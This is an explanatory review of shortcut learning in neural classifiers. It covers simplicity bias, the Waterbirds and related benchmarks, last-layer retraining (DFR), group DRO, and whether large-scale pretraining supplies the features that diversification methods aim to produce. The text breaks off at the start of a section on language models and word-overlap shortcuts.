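# Whether Large-Scale Pretraining Removes the Need for Feature Diversification

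## What are shortcuts, feature diversification and pretraining?

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious feature, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Neural networks that classify images or text often rely on shortcuts, and they lose accuracy when those properties no longer predict the label. Feature diversification methods counter this by making one or more models learn or use several different predictive features. Pretraining means training a network on a very large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. A pretrained network may already have the features that diversification is supposed to produce, in which case a fix that takes much less computation might be enough.

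### Core and spurious features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many examples of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A network that recognises cows on grassland fails on a cow on a beach because it learned to predict "cow" from the grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Testing on a random sample of held-back images, which is the usual check, does not expose either failure because those images contain the same coincidences as the training images.

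A core feature, unlike a spurious one, defines the label, as the bird does in a picture labelled "bird". Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, write an image as x = ρ(z_inv, z_e), where z_inv is the core features (webbed feet, feather colour), z_e is features of the surroundings, and ρ is the process that turns both into pixels. The network receives only x and the label. Nothing in the pixels marks a feature as core, and the same feature can be core in one task and spurious in another. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also trained networks to name the background of bird pictures, which makes the bird the shortcut.

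### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that separates the classes with a single cut is simpler than one in which the classes alternate in bands. The paper gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour needs little more than one cut and fails only on polar bears, while shape is harder to compute but almost always right.

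Their best-known experiment stacks two small images into one, with a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In one class a zero always sits above a car, and in the other a one always sits above a truck. Either half is nearly enough to tell the classes apart, since a standard network trained on the photographs alone reaches 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained four standard architectures on the stacked images, and all of them reached 100%. They then shuffled one half at a time across images, so that it no longer carried information about the label. The networks turned out to be using only the digit, because shuffling the photographs had no effect on the predictions or even on the numerical scores behind them, while shuffling the digits scrambled those scores completely.

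The digit was a perfect predictor, but Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour on artificial data where the simple feature was the worse one. The simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features each allowed 100%, yet the networks scored about 95% on test data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100% from the same number of examples. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because the combination still depended only on the simplest feature. These datasets were built to provoke the effect, and the gap in complexity between a digit and a photograph of a truck is wider than most gaps in real data. The results therefore show how extreme the bias can be, but are weaker evidence of how extreme it usually is.

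In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps on batches of examples. Each input is a string of d entries, all +1 or −1. The core feature is whether the first two entries agree, which determines the label, so neither entry helps alone. The shortcut is the third entry, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They proved that the weight on the shortcut grows first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most of the examples by a wide margin, learning slows down and the core feature stays suppressed. If λ shrinks towards zero quickly enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even with enough data to learn the core feature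 had the shortcut been absent. For a constant λ, only preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature while keeping the shortcut. Most benchmarks have a constant share of exceptions, so they are closer to this second case.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it looked for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule costs L bits to state, plus D extra bits for each of N examples on account of its imperfect predictions, so the total is L + N·D. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D than the core feature. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of examples beyond which the core feature is the cheaper choice:

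N = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

On coloured handwritten digits, trained networks switched features along the path this account predicts. In the hardest case, where the shortcut and the core feature fit the training labels equally well, the formula's denominator is zero, so more data of the same kind will not make the network switch, however much is added.

Simplicity bias can sometimes help. Marty and colleagues describe settings in which it keeps a network from relying on complicated cues that hold only in the training environments. The bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at a more even pace, on images of digits with an added spurious pixel. SGD performed better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, while Muon performed better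 once the pixel was bright.

### Ordinary training, groups and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. It does nothing specific to prevent shortcuts. If a shortcut works for 95% of the examples, the remaining 5% contribute little to the average.

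The standard benchmark for studying this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) constructed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, here the background, so Waterbirds has four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists their sizes. The right-hand columns below show how a classifier that used only the background would perform.

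| Group | Training images | Prediction from background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | landbird | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | waterbird | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | landbird | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | waterbird | 100% |

This classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images right, an average accuracy of 95%, without using the bird at all. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups, is 0%. The 240 images in the two middle rows are the minority examples, where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. A training set with no such examples has complete correlation between the shortcut and the label.

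"Average accuracy" on Waterbirds means accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background classifier would score 50% on a plain average. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and later papers do the same.

Real networks fall between the two extremes. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but generalized poorly from those 56 to new ones. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to the training recipe. The same kind of network scored 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data, while Izmailov and colleagues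 report 68.9% and Kirichenko and colleagues 73.8% with their own recipes, so a gain of a few points over somebody else's baseline is weak evidence for a method.

Five other datasets recur in this literature:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities; the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences; the task is to say whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never".
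- CivilComments contains online comments; the task is to detect toxic ones, and the shortcut is a mention of a gender, racial, religious or LGBT identity.
- WILDS-FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes of building and land use, and its groups are world regions, of which Africa and Oceania each supply about 2% of the training images.
- The chest X-ray set CXR-14 serves for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), where the shortcut is a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition.

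The datasets pose different problems. On Waterbirds, the classifier should ignore the background. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a classifier for the satellite images need not ignore the region, but it has to work well in both rare and common regions, and on test images taken in later years. The X-ray set has no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so relying on the drain does no harm when one is present, but it can lead the classifier to miss sick patients who have not yet received one. The shortcuts also vary in strength. Based on the group sizes Izmailov and colleagues report, 76% of the MultiNLI training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, while 58% of toxic comments mention a listed identity, compared with 38% of non-toxic ones.

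### Pretraining, linear probing and full fine-tuning

A classification network has a backbone, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a head, a final linear layer that weights those features to give a prediction. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar et al. (2022) write this as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where B is the backbone's weights and v is the head's. Pretraining produces a backbone B₀ and can use labelled photographs, as in ImageNet; unlabelled images; images with captions; or plain text, as with BERT, a language model trained on books and English Wikipedia. It greatly improves accuracy on ordinary test data. For example, pretraining a ResNet-50 on unlabelled ImageNet images raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 98%.

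There are two common ways to adapt such a network to a downstream task, the task of interest. Linear probing freezes the backbone at B₀ and trains only the head v, so it can reweight existing features but cannot create new ones. Full fine-tuning starts from B₀ and updates v and B together, so it can create features but also overwrite useful ones. Both normally use downstream training data that contains the shortcut, so the head can still rely on the background even when the backbone is frozen. Last-layer retraining also refits only the head, but on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Its best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

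Pretraining alone does not eliminate shortcuts. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds had started from ImageNet weights, and nearly all published results on that dataset start from a pretrained network. The effects of scale and of better ways to use what pretraining provides remain open questions. Geirhos and colleagues were sceptical about scale in 2020, arguing that shortcut opportunities do not vanish when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Ghosal and Li later varied the size of the pretraining set, comparing the 1,000-category version of ImageNet with the version that has about 21,000 categories.

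### Feature diversification

A training set with a strong shortcut can be fitted by several different classifiers. One may use the background and another the bird, and both fit almost all the labels. Ordinary training produces one of them, usually the one favoured by the network's built-in biases. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage alternative. In the diversification stage, training produces several classifiers that all fit the labels but rely on different features. The methods DivDis and D-BAT do this by making the classifiers disagree on additional unlabelled data. In the disambiguation stage, somebody picks one of the classifiers using further information, such as a few labelled examples from the setting where the model will work. This stage cannot help if none of the classifiers uses the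 core feature. Other diversification methods aim to train a single network with a richer set of features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, returns to the stacked digits and photographs and reports networks that do use the photograph half.

### Three questions in one

Whether pretraining makes all this unnecessary is really three questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

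Poor worst-group accuracy does not establish whether the backbone contains the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on stacked images whose two halves were completely correlated. Worst-group accuracy was 0%, as earlier work on simplicity bias would suggest. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the same networks' features, using data in which the halves varied independently. When the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, the new classifier recovered the core feature with high accuracy. Recovery was much less successful for cars and trucks under complete correlation, but it worked well when even 1% of the training images broke the correlation.

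Training may not use the features learned in pretraining. A backbone may encode the bird very well while the head gives most of its weight to the background. Fine-tuning may also change the backbone and weaken a feature that was present after pretraining.

When two features predict the label equally well in the training data, those data can't determine which feature is right. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified by position. People expect it to classify by shape, but the training pictures fit both rules equally well, and better feature extraction wouldn't change that. In Waterbirds, the 240 minority examples supply the missing information. When the correlation is complete, that information has to come from other data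 or from a person who knows what the label means. Pretraining could conceivably supply it by making the core feature easier to use, but that would be a preference built into the network, and it could just as well favour the wrong feature.

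## Do pretrained networks already contain the features a robust classifier needs?

Pretrained image networks contain most of the features that a robust classifier of birds or faces needs. The best-known evidence dates from 2022, when researchers froze trained backbones and fitted new heads to them, and newer backbones have since given similar results. For text, satellite images and X-rays, however, networks still learn much of the necessary features from the downstream data.

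### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) as a cheap repair for a network that relies on a shortcut. Besides the training set it needs a small "reweighting" set with group labels. In the main version this comes from the validation data, which the backbone never saw in training. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the whole network on the training set with ordinary training, without group labels.
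2. Discard the head.
3. Run the reweighting examples through the backbone, save the features, and rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
4. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
5. Fit a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) to the features of this balanced subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different random samples and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new head.

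In the balanced subsets each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. With labels yᵢ = ±1 and saved features zᵢ for m examples, step 5 chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

(1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + α Σ |wⱼ|

The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, a linear classifier can fit accidental patterns, because the balanced subsets are small relative to the number of features. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so a balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each image. Kirichenko and colleagues set α by fitting on half of the validation data and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. Averaging helped most on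 CelebA, where a single fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

The new head raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps prediction on data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

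Most of the information about birds must already have been in the backbone, because the balanced images were not enough to train the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

### Using a new head as a measurement

A new linear head can only reweight features the backbone already has. If the new head correctly classifies waterbirds on land, this shows that the backbone already represented the bird in a form a linear classifier can use. Worst-group accuracy after refitting the head therefore measures the quality of the backbone's core features, independently of how the original head weighted them.

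A simpler test would be to remove the shortcut from the picture. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. It scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when shown the same birds on a plain grey background, close to the 94.7% of a network trained with balanced backgrounds. But this kind of test can mislead. In the stacked images of digits and photographs, a blacked-out digit looks more like a one than a zero, because a one has fewer white pixels, so the network may still predict from the empty half. A refitted head avoids this problem because researchers can test it on complete images.

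Kirichenko and colleagues also found a reason why refitting works so well on Waterbirds. The network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network had processed the two almost independently and combined them only at the end, so a new head could give the background less weight without losing information about the bird. Refitting worked even when the label and the spurious feature were perfectly correlated in the pretrained networks' downstream training set. After their heads were refitted on balanced training data, these networks went from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

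Linear classifiers can read some information from almost any network, so a high score after refitting does not prove that training taught the network the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network only on the handwritten digits in the upper half of the stacked images, then fitting a head to recognise the lower half. Accuracy was 92.5% when the lower half was another digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Only scores above these levels are evidence that training on the core feature improved the network's representation of it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a similar result for DINOv3, a recent image network pretrained without labels. A linear model predicted the positions of objects from DINOv3's features with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.88. With random weights, the same architecture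 reached 0.66 after the linear model's regularisation penalty was tuned, though it remained much worse at locating animals.

A low score is not proof that the feature is absent, either. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that linear classifiers have a simplicity bias of their own. They describe the features as a set of uncorrelated directions, with variance λₖ along direction k. If vₖ measures how much that direction contributes to the classifier's score, the usual penalty on squared weights equals

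Σ vₖ² / λₖ

A direction with 100 times the variance of another can make the same contribution to the classifier's output with a hundredth of the regularization penalty. If the background varies more than the bird across the saved features, the penalty will favor the background. Whitening removes this bias by rescaling all directions to equal variance before the fit. It improved DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even compared with the feature-by-feature rescaling in step 3, but made no significant difference to DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI. A DFR score is therefore better read as a lower bound on what the backbone contains.

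### Does group DRO learn better features?

Before DFR, the leading method for this problem was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019. Instead of the average loss, group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of [ average loss on group g + C/√n_g ]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant the user chooses. The added term is larger for small groups because networks generalise less well from few examples. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land can affect the network far more than they do in ordinary training. The method needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs group labels only for the reweighting set.

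Group DRO trains all the layers, so its success could come from better features or from a better head. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by using DFR to train a new head on networks from both kinds of training. If group DRO had learned better core features, its advantage should have remained after the heads were replaced. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The group DRO figures come from the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

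| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, new head | Group DRO | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| WILDS-FMoW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO led by about 22 points before refitting and trailed by about one point afterwards. On CelebA, its lead shrank from 47 points to less than two. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their heads were already close to optimal. The satellite images of WILDS-FMoW are an exception. The validation and test images there are more recent than the training images, so a new head fitted to the validation images also adapts to the later years.

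Izmailov and colleagues concluded that group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better, and found the same for two simpler methods that balance the training examples by group or by class. After refitting the head, no method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Stopping training early also helped mainly by improving the head. Training group DRO networks for too long lowered their worst-group accuracy, but a new head recovered most of it. On CelebA, a network trained without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings before refitting and the highest after it.

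Given these results, higher worst-group accuracy is not enough to show that a method such as feature diversification learns better features, since a better head could also explain the gain. The comparison has to be repeated after fitting a new head to every network on the same data. However, all the networks in the table started from pretrained weights. Ordinary training and group DRO may have ended up with equally good features because both inherited them from pretraining.

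### Backbones with no training on the downstream task

Fitting the new head straight onto a pretrained backbone shows how much it inherited. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three versions of a ResNet-50, each with a head fitted by DFR:

| Training of the backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Downstream data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then downstream data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

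On Waterbirds, nearly all of the useful features came from ImageNet. The 4,795 training images were too few for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch, and it scored close to 50%, the level of random guessing. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and a network trained only on those did better than a frozen ImageNet backbone. Combining the two worked best on both datasets.

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with larger backbones. Their own ResNet-50 scored 88.2% on Waterbirds without any training on its images, compared with about 91% for group DRO, which trained the same architecture on the whole labelled training set. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, reached 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. On CelebA, the still larger ConvNeXt XLarge reached 88.3% without training on the dataset, while the best backbone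 trained on CelebA reached 92.2%.

The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks, because ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so the network had already learned to tell those birds apart from labelled photographs. Its score is evidence that a pretrained network can reuse a distinction it was trained to make, but much weaker evidence about tasks whose categories did not appear in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues advised against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. If a backbone can already distinguish the birds, a diversification method has little to add on this dataset, and a negative result there would not generalise.

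### Does the kind of pretraining matter?

Izmailov and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 on the downstream data from five starting points: random weights, ImageNet pretraining with labels, and ImageNet pretraining without labels by three methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). They then refitted each network's head. Pretraining with labels gave the best results, but the label-free methods came close. The randomly initialised network was far behind on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat behind on CelebA. Labels in pretraining are therefore helpful but not essential, though they may explain some of the success on birds.

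The pattern was similar for text. After refitting, BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 45.4% when training started from random weights, 73.8% after pretraining on English text and 72.0% after pretraining on Wikipedia in many languages.

The choice of backbone had a much larger effect than the choice between ordinary training and group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 image networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite and X-ray datasets. On every dataset except the X-rays, a network's worst-group accuracy after refitting was almost linearly related to its average accuracy before refitting. The best results came from ConvNeXt networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k. One of them, further trained on the 1,000-category ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after ordinary training on that dataset and a new head. The networks differ in size, architecture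 and pretraining data, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of scale.

### Where pretrained features fall short

Satellite images and chest X-rays look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. On both datasets, every backbone that Izmailov and colleagues tested produced better features after training on the downstream data. The best worst-region accuracy on the satellite images was 50.6%, from a ConvNeXt Small. That was above the 47.6% that topped the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time, but the model still misclassified about half of the images from that region.

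On the X-rays, refitting raised the worst group's AUC only slightly, from 68.8% to 71.6%. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and Izmailov and colleagues used it because sick patients are rare in this dataset. They had no images of healthy patients with a drain, so they could not balance the groups and instead fitted the head on all the validation data. The small gain suggests that the original head was already using the features about as well as it could, and that better performance would need better features or better data.

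The gap was largest for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI after refitting the head, for language models with and without training on the task. DeBERTa is newer than BERT.

| Language model | Pretraining only | Pretraining and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

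Guessing among three answers gives 33% accuracy, so a linear head could extract almost nothing useful about the relation between two sentences from a frozen BERT. The information may have been present in a form that a linear head cannot use, and training on MultiNLI may have only made it accessible. Either way, refitting the head of the pretrained model was not enough. DeBERTa's features were much better before any training on the task, so better pretraining clearly helped, but training on the task still added at least 23 points.

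Training on a dataset with a shortcut can also make the shortcut easier or harder for a head to predict from the network's features. Izmailov and colleagues used the same procedure to predict the spurious feature before and after such training. Training BERT-Base on MultiNLI raised worst-group accuracy for predicting negation words from 69.9% to 83.6%. On CelebA, training made gender harder to predict from the features of many of the networks.

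An ImageNet backbone does not represent every useful feature equally well, even on ordinary photographs. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture, while people mostly go by shape. On pictures where the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new head on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, but considerably reduced accuracy on normal photographs. A new head therefore increased reliance on shape, but shape became dominant only when the backbone was also trained on those images.

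### Newer backbones

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these tests to networks pretrained on far more data. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted several kinds of head to four frozen backbones. The first is DINOv2, which, like its successor DINOv3, learns from images without labels. The second is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The other two are a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, and a ResNet-50 that had been trained on each downstream dataset before they froze it. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the best head for each backbone. DFR gave the best head for every backbone on Waterbirds and for the ResNet-50 on CelebA, and group DRO gave the best head in the other cases.

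| Backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| CLIP | 83.8% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the dataset | 81.2% | 85.1% |

The DINOv2 result on Waterbirds addresses part of the objection about ImageNet-22k. DINOv2 learned without labels, so it was never taught species names, although its pretraining images may well have included the same kinds of bird. DINOv2 came last on CelebA, where CLIP was best, so no backbone had the best features for both tasks. The table is weaker evidence that frozen backbones beat trained ones, because Octadion and colleagues used a deliberately simple training recipe for the ResNet-50. Its 81.2% is far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with DFR. Octadion and colleagues also fitted their DFR heads with one fixed penalty strength, without the tuning in the original procedure, so some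 of the other scores may be too low.

DINOv2 also clearly contained features that ordinary training left unused. A head fitted to its CelebA features with ordinary training scored 20.3% on the worst group, while the group DRO head scored 84.6% on the same features.

More indirect evidence comes from CUB, the dataset of bird photographs from which Sagawa and colleagues cut out the birds for Waterbirds. The task in CUB is to name the species, which requires much finer distinctions than separating waterbirds from landbirds. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear heads on frozen features reached 92.4% with the largest DINOv3 model and 90.3% with SigLIP g/16, a network trained on images and captions. But the original photographs show birds in their natural habitats, so a head can still use the background to some extent, and the figures are averages that could hide poor results on unusual backgrounds.

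*Stranger Things* (2026) compared accuracy on objects in typical and atypical scenes. With a standard linear head on a frozen DINOv3 model, the gap was 23.9 points. Changing only the head's training images, through augmentation and a different sampling scheme, reduced it to 6.0 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the head, as it had on Waterbirds in 2022. No change to the head's training data closed the rest, but training the whole network with the same approach eliminated the gap. The paper attributes the remainder to the frozen features, which may already associate objects with their usual surroundings. The gap for a standard head was also larger for DINOv3 than for DINOv2 (21.5 points) or the original DINO (19.3), so newer pretraining had not reduced this dependence on context.

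### Could diversification improve the features?

Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any training method can produce much better features than ordinary training does for a given backbone. Group DRO did not, but it was not designed to look for additional features. They had not tested methods that are, and named DivDis and combinations of several networks among the candidates. Such a test would have to compare the networks after refitting their heads, and how much it could show would depend largely on the dataset. The best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 97.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. It was 50.6% on satellite images and 84.8% on sentence pairs, so a method that finds missing features could improve accuracy more on those datasets.

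## Does a pretrained model rely less on shortcuts after ordinary fine-tuning?

After ordinary fine-tuning, a pretrained network usually does better on minority groups than one trained from scratch, and a larger pretraining set usually helps more. But the advantage depends on the minority examples in the downstream data, and in some experiments it disappears once researchers account for the pretrained network's higher overall accuracy. Results from refitted heads are not evidence on this question, because the heads are fitted to data in which the shortcut no longer works, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the shortcut still predicts most of the labels.

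### Larger pretraining sets

Ghosal and Li fine-tuned all the weights of many networks on Waterbirds with ordinary training. For twelve of these networks, they fine-tuned both a version pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images in 1,000 categories) and one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images, by their count). The table shows the largest network from each of four families. Swin and DeiT-III are vision transformers, while BiT and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks.

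| Network | Average, ImageNet-1k | Average, ImageNet-21k | Worst group, ImageNet-1k | Worst group, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 92.3% | 95.7% | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| DeiT-III-Base | 91.6% | 95.7% | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| BiT R50x3 | 87.0% | 94.9% | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.3% | 93.1% | 66.1% | 76.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose for all twelve networks, by 6.4 to 27.8 points. Each network fitted the training set perfectly from both starting points, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the gain came from better generalisation to new images. The pretraining set also changed the effect of network size. Larger networks did better in every family after ImageNet-21k pretraining, but the largest network was not the best in any family after ImageNet-1k pretraining.

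The gains were smaller on CelebA, where Ghosal and Li used grey rather than blond hair as the label. About 80% of the grey-haired people in their training set were men. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points for DeiT-III-Base (from 87.2% to 93.7%) and by 1.5 points for the largest BiT network.

They also tested reliance on the background more directly by pasting the same bird onto a land and a water background. When the background changed, the transformer ViT-B/16 kept its prediction for 93.9% of the birds it had classified correctly. Every network in this test was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the test compares architectures and can't show whether the size of the pretraining set matters.

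The Waterbirds gains don't isolate the effect of scale either. ImageNet-21k, also called ImageNet-22k, has labels for many of the Waterbirds species, so pretraining on it adds both more images and more training in naming birds. The fine-tuning recipe can matter as much as the pretraining set. When Ghosal and Li added CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and blends their labels, the worst-group accuracy of the smallest BiT network fell from 75.1% to 40.8%. Both runs started from the same ImageNet-21k weights.

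### Waterbirds with fewer minority examples

Ghosal and Li attributed the benefit to better generalisation from minority examples. To test this, they removed a growing share of the 56 waterbirds on land and fine-tuned two networks on the remaining data, the transformer ViT-S/16 and the smallest BiT. Both networks did worse with fewer of these examples, though the transformer did better than BiT at each fraction they tried. With 90% removed, leaving about five images, BiT was close to random guessing on the worst group.

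The experiment shows that minority examples matter to pretrained networks and that one architecture uses them better than another. But both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining makes a network use these examples well.

Ghosal and Li got better evidence on that point from a second experiment, in which they shrank all four groups by the same proportion. A quarter of the dataset has 1,199 images, including 13 of waterbirds on land. The table compares those results with the ones for the full dataset.

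| Network | ImageNet-1k, all images | ImageNet-21k, a quarter of the images | ImageNet-21k, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 69.6% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 69.8% | 67.2% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-III-Small | 65.1% | 63.7% | 76.2% |
| BiT R50x3 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 80.5% |
| BiT R101x1 | 64.9% | 65.2% | 77.5% |
| BiT R50x1 | 63.5% | 63.1% | 75.1% |

All six networks reached about the same worst-group accuracy when pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on a quarter of the Waterbirds images as when pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned on all of them. With a tenth of the images, only five of which showed waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy fell to between 49.3% and 60.6%.

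The background predicted the label equally well in the full and the reduced datasets, so a stronger shortcut can't explain the decline. But the networks also had fewer ordinary examples of each kind of bird, and their average accuracy fell (from 95.7% to 86.0% for DeiT-III-Base with a tenth of the data), so the missing minority examples may account for only part of the decline.

### Language models and word overlap

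The idea that pretraining works through minority examples came from research on language models. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied two tasks in which shared words are a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the second sentence of a pair usually follows from the first when both use the same words. The test set HANS contains pairs for which this fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists". In QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, the task is to identify paraphrases, and questions that use the same words are usually paraphrases. The test set PAWS contains pairs that use the same words but are not paraphrases, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

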